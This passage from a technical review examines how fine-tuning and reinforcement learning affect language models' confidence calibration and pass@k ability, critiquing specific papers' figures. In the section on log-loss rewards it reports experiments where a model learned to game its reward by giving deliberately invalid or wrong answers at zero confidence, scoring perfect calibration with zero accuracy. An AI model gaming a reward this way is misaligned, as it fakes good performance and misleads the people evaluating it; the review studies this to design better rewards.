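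The comparison is also confounded because only the GRPO models wrote a trace before answering, which pushes the answer token's probability close to 1 regardless of training. The table has only one row for each starting model, so we can't tell from it how much of SFT's advantage would remain if the starting model had also answered without a trace. A cleaner test would measure every model with and without a trace, or use agreement among samples for all of them.

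The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which can make the scores better than they would be on new questions. They also did not report AUROC, so the effect of SFT on discrimination is unknown.

For content moderation, a simple correction after training removed much of GRPO's calibration disadvantage relative to SFT. Yaldiz and colleagues used part of the moderation data to fit isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a value from a fitted curve that never falls as confidence rises. On the remaining examples, ECE for the three GRPO models fell from 10.7–12.2% to 4.1–4.9%. The uncorrected SFT models had an ECE of 3.5–5.3% on the full test. The correction was less reliable on XSTest, where it left the smallest model at 12.8% but brought the largest down to 1.6%.

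### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with the model's long reasoning mode turned off. They measured confidence in two ways, from the probabilities of the response's tokens and from a number the model stated after its answer. The table shows averages over MATH-500 and two editions each of the AIME and AMC competitions. PCE is the calibration error from overconfidence only.

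| Confidence | Model | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated figure | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated figure | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. They emphasize that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 and report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. But ECE fell during the same training, and PCE also fell when measured using stated confidence.

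Some of these figures are inconsistent under the paper's own definitions. PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, but after GRPO the paper reports a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The paper reports the rise in confidence on AIME 2024, where accuracy after GRPO was 42.5%. With an average confidence of 0.98, ECE must be at least 0.55, but the paper gives 0.370. The researchers may have computed PCE only over the answers in overconfident bins, or measured average confidence on different answers. The size of the increase in overconfidence is therefore uncertain.

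The token measure has another problem. The paper defines it as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which would be close to zero for a long response. An average confidence of 0.88 must therefore come from some correction for length. The corrected measure describes how predictable the wording is, token by token, and a model can write predictable text and still give a wrong answer.

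For stated confidence, ECE and PCE are nearly equal, which means the model was overconfident almost everywhere. Its average stated confidence must therefore have been close to accuracy plus ECE, about 0.90 before training and 0.95 after. Confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by 11, so ECE improved even though the model became more confident. Its stated confidence also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC falling to 0.532, barely better than chance.

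Studies of reasoning models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about stated confidence, depending on which metric they report. A study that reports only ECE would find that GRPO improved calibration here, while one that reports AUROC would find that the model's stated confidence had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The effect of GRPO also depends on the task. When Ma's team trained the same starting model to write code, AUROC rose on all three test sets, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one edition of LiveCodeBench, so GRPO doesn't always damage discrimination. ECE fell on both editions of LiveCodeBench but rose slightly on HumanEval+, from 0.077 to 0.083. These results come from one model, and the AIME tests have only 30 questions each, so small differences deserve little weight.

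### When SFT changes the ranking

The theory predicts that SFT preserves calibration on questions like those in its training data, but it gives little indication of whether better answers still get higher confidence than worse ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* examines this for translation, question answering and mathematics. It compares six models, from the small BART to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, before and after SFT, using 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities, differences between sampled outputs, or both. It evaluates these scores with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures discrimination.

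SFT made the quality of confidence scores worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of task, model and score, and better in the other 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that got better. The paper concludes that SFT changes the quality of confidence scores substantially, and that nobody can predict from the starting model whether it will improve or worsen.

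The detailed results cast doubt on that conclusion. For BART on question answering, PRR changed by +0.626 with average token probability and by −0.638 with average token entropy. On mathematics, the changes were −0.467 and +0.467. Entropy is high when the model is unsure, so it has to be reversed before it can serve as a confidence score. Without that step, any improvement in PRR with token probability would appear as a similar decline with entropy.

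The results for BART, Flan-T5 and Llama 3.1-8B show the same pattern. In each task, five of the 12 scores moved in one direction and the other seven in the opposite direction, with one exception among 108 figures. The seven include both entropies and two measures of how much the samples differ, all of which normally rise with uncertainty. If the researchers didn't reverse these scores, the results would split almost evenly whatever effect SFT had.

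Reversing those seven would make the results depend mainly on the task. For these three models, SFT would have improved the ranking in translation and question answering and worsened it in mathematics. This reading is based on the pattern in the published figures, and confirming it would require checking the paper's code.

Before fine-tuning, a model may not know the task well enough to make a real attempt at an answer, so the paper also compares each model after its first and last rounds of training. Between those points, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two declines were significant. Most of the clear changes therefore came early, when the models were still learning what kind of output to produce.

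The paper also looks at individual outputs, where SFT tended to make scores based on token probabilities too high and those based on agreement among samples too low. Asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place, one model correctly answered yes with a confidence of 0.39 before SFT, but answered no with a confidence of 0.70 afterwards. One reason is that confidence rises when an output resembles the training data, whether or not the output is good. A translation in a familiar style can therefore get a high score despite a serious error.

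The amount of training also matters. PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass through the training data to the next, and the best confidence score for a model sometimes changed during training. Overfitting may contribute. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text begins to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves, which can leave a classifier overconfident. Several passes through a small set of examples could have the same effect on a language model. A developer can check for this by tracking log loss on held-out questions and comparing the checkpoint where it is lowest with the one where accuracy is highest.

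### Current commercial models

These experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters and brief reinforcement learning. Ma's team trained for about 120 steps, and Yaldiz's team used 500 examples per task. Developers of the leading commercial models train for much longer and rarely release the checkpoints from before and after each stage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in the recent release reports they checked. Outside researchers can test the finished models, but without the earlier checkpoints they can't tell which stage of training improved or worsened a model's calibration.

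## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Plain RLVR leads to overconfidence because its reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Since 2025, several research teams have therefore trained models to state a confidence figure with each answer, either by rewarding accurate figures or by giving the model examples that contain them. Nearly all of these methods lower ECE. A correction such as temperature scaling can often lower it with less compute, so the training is worthwhile only if it also improves discrimination or carries over to unfamiliar questions.

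### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = z − (q − z)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

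p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence q equals p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model still gets more reward for answers that are more likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.16.

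The reward needs the correctness term because without it a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and rewarded its whole response for calibration alone, its accuracy dropped to zero and its ECE was a perfect 0.

Log loss fails even with the correctness term. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be

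p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the expected reward is about −0.19, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with q = 0, scores 0. The expected reward is negative for any p below about 0.65, so a model less sure than that scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose. A larger bonus for correctness narrows this range but can't eliminate it. If a right answer earned 5 points instead of 1, deliberate mistakes would still score higher when p is below about 2%. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

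Damani's team tested the prediction on an artificial task. A model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes of unknown probability and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. Training with log loss made the model choose −1 nearly every time, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration scores were perfect. Training with the Brier term gave an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. The prompt mentioned the invalid answer, which made this strategy easy to find. On HotpotQA, training with log loss didn't cause this failure, and accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%.

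### What RLCR changed

For the main experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both of the needed paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table also includes results for a classifier, a second model trained to judge the RLVR model's solutions.

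| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Plain RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Plain RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Plain RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but again only because accuracy rose, by 23 points. Average confidence also rose, from about 0.93 to 1.00 if the model was overconfident throughout. The RLVR model's stated confidence was near 1 for every answer, which is why its AUROC is 0.50. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

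Even that rise depends on how the evaluator asks for the model's confidence. The researchers normally got the RLVR model's confidence by adding a sentence to the end of its response. When they instead prompted it to analyse its uncertainty first, as RLCR models do, its ECE on the other datasets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's. The RLCR model kept most of its advantage without the analysis, with an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets, so the reward matters more than the prompt.

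Much of the improvement on HotpotQA also comes from a change in the overall level of stated confidence. The RLVR model's Brier score was 0.37. Replacing all its stated confidences with a constant 0.63 would lower the score to 0.23, close to RLCR's 0.21. Correcting the level could not produce RLCR's rise in AUROC to 0.69, or its AUROC of 0.68 on datasets it had not trained on.

RLCR also worked on other models, but less well on a stronger one. With Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after plain RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR, while AUROC was 0.53 after RLVR and 0.58 after RLCR. AUROC differed more on the other datasets, where it was 0.62 after RLVR and 0.71 after RLCR.

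In a separate experiment on mathematics, a short round of SFT before RLCR raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. Accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, against 50.9% for RLCR without SFT. The model often reached the right answer in its trace and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the gap came from this error rather than from a loss of general ability.

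### The dispute over accuracy

In Damani's experiments, RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one point. Ma and colleagues argue that we should expect a larger drop, because training for accuracy and training for calibration push an overconfident model in opposite directions.

Suppose the model's right responses to a question tend to be its more confident ones. Making right responses more likely then raises its average confidence. Lowering its average confidence makes confident responses less likely, and a disproportionate share of those are right. Ma and colleagues measure how far the two updates agree as

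agreement = −(slope of the calibration loss as confidence rises) × covariance(correctness, confidence)

For an overconfident model the slope is positive, and they assume that the covariance is positive too, so the agreement is negative.

The proof depends on keeping the accuracy target fixed while the model changes. Suppose the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy. If accuracy can change too, making correct responses more likely also narrows the gap, and the conflict disappears. A model that states its confidence after its answer can also lower the loss without changing the answer.

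A more concrete reason to expect interference is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a model writes four responses to a hard problem, all wrong, three with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.1. Under RLCR their rewards are −0.81, −0.81, −0.81 and −0.01, with a mean of −0.61. The response with a confidence of 0.1 is 0.60 above the mean, so training makes all its tokens more likely, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Under plain RLVR, all four responses would receive the same reward, so the group would provide no training signal.

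Ma's team remove the interference with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). Correctness alone determines the reward for the reasoning and answer tokens, while the confidence tokens get a separate reward:

confidence reward = −|q − target|, where target = λ × (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) × z

The group's share of right answers is a steadier signal than a single outcome, and z lets the model state different confidence for right and wrong responses to the same question. But using the absolute difference can reward miscalibrated confidence. Suppose the model solves a question 60% of the time and λ is 0.5. The target is then 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which it has written, its best figure under absolute error is 0.8, the more common target. With squared error, its best figure would be 0.6, which is calibrated.

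*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also compared RLCR and DCPO with a plain correctness reward. These later papers both used Ma's starting model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy in each study.

| Study | Subject | Plain reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
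| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |

Models trained with RLCR scored between 3.9 points lower and about 1 point higher in accuracy than models trained with the plain reward. The 3.9-point gap shrinks to less than a point when Ma's GRPO model also has to state a confidence, which lowers its score to 57.4%. Much of the remaining difference comes from the small AIME 2024 test. RLCR may therefore lower accuracy, but not inevitably.

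DCPO's accuracy was never more than half a point below that of the plain reward, so separate rewards are the safer choice for accuracy. They don't reliably improve calibration, though. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR in Ma's mathematics tests (0.128 against 0.139) but a higher one in Fan and colleagues' (0.217 against 0.159).

### Broadening the figures before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model actually produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that three open models, before any calibration training, gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. The paper shows why this habit is hard to train away. For each possible figure, the push that training gives is

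push = probability of stating the figure × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 0.95 on 99% of its attempts and 0.30 on the other 1%. The average reward is about 0.42 higher for stating 0.30 than for stating 0.95, but the push towards 0.30 is only about 0.004 because the model rarely states it. If the model stated 0.30 on 20% of its attempts, the push would be about 0.07.

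After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

CalibSFT, the paper's remedy, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The developers sample 50 responses to each training question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0 or 1. The model learns to state confidence from all the selected responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes.

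The next table compares the methods using the CalibSFT paper's tests of Qwen3-8B, with training on mathematics only. "Other subjects" averages eight datasets, mostly of factual questions and reading comprehension. Rewarding Doubt, a method first published in 2025, takes a finished RLVR model and trains only its confidence. The tests did not include CREDO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose.

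| Method | How it trains confidence | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Plain RLVR | Not at all | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | One reward for answer and confidence | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| DCPO | Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 64.7% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
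| Rewarding Doubt | A second stage for confidence alone | 65.6% | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| CalibSFT | Example responses with target figures | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Examples first, then one reward | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| CREDO | Direct correction of a probability read from two tokens | – | – | – | – | – |

CalibSFT alone lowered ECE in mathematics about as much as RLCR did. On other subjects, it brought the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy but made the model worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC below the starting model's. Adding RLCR corrected the ranking, and the combination had the best calibration and discrimination in the table. CalibSFT also improved the other reinforcement-learning methods its developers tried, and it lowered ECE on all six benchmarks they used for a second model,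 Google's Gemma 4 E2B.

### Changing how the figure is read

Fan and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that a model that writes its confidence as text tends to reuse a few numbers, so right and wrong answers often get the same confidence. In their mathematics tests, an operator had 15 usable thresholds for deferral with the RLCR model and 22 with the DCPO model.

CREDO gives the model a place to express confidence without writing a number. The developers reserve two tokens, H for high and L for low, and compute

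confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This figure varies smoothly with the model's weights, so training can adjust it directly by reducing its squared difference from a target. The target is again a mix of the response's outcome and its group's accuracy. If the model writes its confidence as a number instead, training has to sample numbers, score them and make the good ones more likely. CREDO also gives extra weight to surprising responses, such as confident mistakes, when training the model to answer.

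CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3% in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.094, an AUROC of 0.933 and 372 usable thresholds. Without the extra weight on surprises, accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's, but AUROC was still 0.904. These results are promising, but they come from a comparison of components that used a single random seed.

A control in the same paper weakens the case for the older methods. Fan's team took the trained models and replaced each stated confidence with a probability-weighted average of the digits the model might have written, which requires no further training. In mathematics, this raised the plain GRPO model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864. With the same averaging, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.852 and DCPO 0.858. The three models could therefore rank their answers about equally well, and RLCR's apparent advantage in discrimination came from how plain GRPO wrote its confidence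 figures.

RLCR still had a lower ECE than plain GRPO under this reading (0.163 against 0.192), but a fitted correction might close that gap. An evaluator with access to token probabilities should therefore compare any calibration-trained model with a plain RLVR model that has both the better reading and a fitted correction. Training the model to state a calibrated number can still be worthwhile for users who see only that number.

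### Transfer to other subjects and tasks

Rewarding Doubt trained only on mathematics, but its gains partly transferred to other subjects. ECE fell from the starting model's 0.47 to 0.24, while AUROC rose less, from 0.66 to 0.70. Damani's team had less success with a similar two-stage method, which trained only the analysis and confidence of an RLVR model. Its AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. The team suggests that a finished RLVR model may be a poor starting point.

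An unfamiliar dataset can also make a bad method look good. Damani's plain RLVR model stated 85–100% confidence on everything, and it happened to be right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so it appeared well calibrated there. To show that calibration transfers, a study therefore needs test sets on which the model's accuracy varies.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer more systematically by applying supervised fine-tuning to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and measured what share matched the most common one. They then measured how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to give the most common answer and state that accuracy as its confidence. For example, if answers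 with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the target confidence would be about 60%.

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini. For the three familiar datasets, the researchers trained and tested the model on different questions from the same source. For the unfamiliar datasets, they trained it on all three familiar ones together.

| Test set | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
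|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (familiar) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K (familiar) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (unfamiliar) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (unfamiliar) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (unfamiliar) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On familiar datasets the gains were large. More accurate answers don't explain them, since accuracy changed by only 1 point on average (95% interval 0 to 3). On unfamiliar datasets AUROC rose by only 0.04 to 0.06, and ECE on TruthfulQA got worse.

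If the model was overconfident throughout, its starting ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K implies that it answered at most about a quarter of these school mathematics problems correctly. It probably answered without working through the steps, so the results may not carry over to models that write a reasoning trace.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version on the raw agreement figures, without converting them to accuracy. Its AUROC was about the same, but its average ECE was 0.27 higher. The model therefore learned from agreement which answers were more likely to be correct, and the conversion set the overall level of its confidence, which a correction after training could also have done.

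In another test, the model had to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task, either making these comparisons or giving a confidence figure for a single question, did not improve the other. Training on both gave GPT-4.1-mini better confidence figures on unfamiliar datasets than training on figures alone, with average AUROC 0.03 higher and ECE 0.04 lower. Llama's figures improved by similar amounts, but its comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

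Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks separately and doesn't use a single estimate of its own reliability for both. A simpler possible explanation is that each kind of training mainly teaches the model to use that task's output format, and the other task needs a different one.

### Knowing its own reliability or spotting hard questions

A model can get good scores by learning which questions look hard. Model D, from the section on scoring, reached an AUROC of 0.81 by stating a confidence of 0.9 on one half of the questions and 0.3 on the other. If the halves were short and long problems, a program that measured only question length would score as well.

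That may be good enough for deferring doubtful cases, but it doesn't support the claim that a model can assess whether its answers are right, and it can fail when the model changes. If further training taught the model to solve long problems but it still gave them a confidence of 0.3, it would be badly underconfident.

To check directly whether a model's confidence reflects more than question difficulty, an evaluator can train outside predictors of whether the model's answers are correct. One predictor gets only the question, and another also gets the model's answer, with or without the trace. The evaluator trains both on the model's graded answers and compares their AUROC with that of the model's own confidence on the same test. If the question-only predictor does as well, the model's confidence may reflect only difficulty. If the model's confidence has a higher AUROC than a predictor given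 everything the model wrote, it probably reflects information about the model's reliability that the text doesn't reveal.

The classifier that Damani's team trained is a partial version of this control, since it took both the question and the full solution as input. Its AUROC was 0.66 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, and 0.78 on mathematics, compared with 0.67. So within the training subject there is little sign that the model's confidence carried information about its reliability that a reader couldn't get from its work. On unfamiliar datasets RLCR did better, with 0.68 against 0.58 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 against 0.55 after training on mathematics.

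That advantage may come from self-knowledge that transfers, or the classifier may have overfitted to its training subject. It could also reflect a difference in the answers being judged, since the classifier rated those of the RLVR model. The classifier was also not fully independent, because it came from the same base model. A stricter test would have a predictor from another model family rate the RLCR model's own answers.

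To test what the written analysis adds, the researchers trained classifiers of three sizes on ordinary RLVR solutions or on RLCR responses with the confidence figure removed. The largest classifier, with 7 billion parameters, did about equally well with both, but the smaller ones were better calibrated with the RLCR responses. This suggests that the signs of a mistake were already present in the solution, and that the analysis made them easier for the smaller classifiers to detect.

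Neither Damani's nor Ma's main comparison includes a question-only predictor, but one of Ma's results suggests how well one might do. In a variant of DCPO, the confidence target was only the group's accuracy, so training never rewarded the model for telling right from wrong answers to the same question. This variant's AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.874, slightly above the full method's 0.861. On that test, a good estimate of each question's difficulty may account for most of the discrimination. The full method did better on AIME 2024 (0.914 against 0.852) and AIME 2025 (0.951 against 0.836), though both tests are small.

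A problem's difficulty isn't always apparent before the model solves it, however. In the *Beyond Calibration* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was no better than chance before it solved a problem and much better afterwards. Damani's team also found that an RLCR model's confidence varied more across different solutions to one question than across repeated analyses of one solution. The model's confidence therefore depends on the particular solution, but the measurement doesn't show whether better solutions got higher confidence.

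An evaluator who already has several answers to each question can test whether a model's confidence reflects more than the difficulty of the question, without training anything. AUROC normally compares right and wrong answers from the whole test, but here the evaluator compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. If a model gives five right and three wrong answers to a question, there are 15 such pairs. A predictor that uses only the question assigns the same confidence to both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the AUROC for the model's own confidence is clearly higher, that confidence reflects something about the particular answer.

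## Comparing what the two models can solve in many attempts

Sampling several answers to each question can also help show whether fine-tuning gave a model a new ability or made it use an old one more reliably. One-attempt accuracy isn't enough to distinguish these, because if the model got a problem wrong before training and right afterwards, the problem may have been beyond the starting model, or the starting model may have been able to solve it once in every fifty tries.

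### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this probability over all the problems.

An evaluator doesn't know p, so the usual method draws n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c right ones. The estimate for the problem is

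pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With 2 right answers among 10 and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 is about 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased for any k up to n, but it is noisiest at k = n, where each problem scores either 0 or 1.

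Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but unable to solve the second.

| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Tuned model | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The tuned model is clearly better for a user who takes the first answer, but the starting model is better for an operator who can run 128 attempts and check the answers with a program.

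### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained versions came from three public RLVR projects, SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples, and used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens for both. They tested the models on six problem sets, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

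The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Results were similar in programming and visual mathematics, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned or distilled.

The lists of solved problems also show that the starting model solved more than the trained one. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a published sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved four that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved one that the starting model missed.

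The researchers also followed one GRPO run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. After 450 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. This fall is less consistent across experiments than the paper's summary suggests. When the team compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the starting model on MATH-500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The evidence is stronger that large gains at k = 1 came with little or no gain at large k.

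Yue and colleagues argue that this result occurs because RLVR learns only from answers the model itself samples. GRPO gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Training also makes rewarded solutions more likely at the expense of rarer ones. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's did not close the gap, so the loss of variety is not the whole explanation.

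DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, solved more problems than its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts tested. A stronger teacher's traces can contain solutions that the student would almost never write, so the student can learn from problems it always fails.

### Lucky answers and checked traces

A model can also reach a right answer by guessing, and a large k gives it many chances. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random each time has a 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 0.64, chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. A starting model that guesses widely could therefore overtake a trained model that repeats one wrong answer.

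Yue's team anticipated this and read the traces behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model solved 25 such problems. The starting model produced at least one correct trace for 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that looked easy to guess. Among the clear cases that remained, the starting model produced a correct trace for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6.

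Such checks are easy to get wrong. The paper's appendix presents a response from Qwen2.5-7B as a correct trace for an AIME problem about 900 residents and the things they own. In it, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when the model subtracts one sum from the other, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

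Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning trace are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator, with c as the number of attempts that meet both conditions. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace several times, and the reliability of this method needs a separate test.

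They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts. When only the final answer had to be right, the starting model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning traces had to be right too, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that test appeared after the starting model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was none on Minerva.

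Wen's team also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning. Suppose a share p of the traces is correct, and correct and flawed traces lead to the right answer with chances α and β. With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, a correct trace has an average advantage of

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever correct traces succeed more often than flawed ones, so training makes correct traces more common. But the proof concerns correct traces that the model already writes, and making those more frequent is compatible with Yue's account.

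The measured gap on AIME is therefore the better argument, though it comes from one pair of models and 60 problems. Part of the gap could come from a judge rejecting sound but untidy traces, since base models often write untidily. Yue and colleagues also found crossing curves in programming, which counters the guessing objection because luck almost never produces code that passes every test.

### Longer and staged training

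Perhaps the trained models had not trained for long enough. ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) reported that longer training on more varied tasks expands the set of problems a model can solve. But *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report, found that simply continuing one run led to a sharp drop in programming scores. The developers restored progress by resetting the optimizer and the reference copy of the model, which is used to limit how far training can change it.

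In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested ProRL's claim question by question. They compared two ProRL models with their starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, on 3,404 questions, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each and often several thousand. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved. Whether a very rare success appears is a matter of chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

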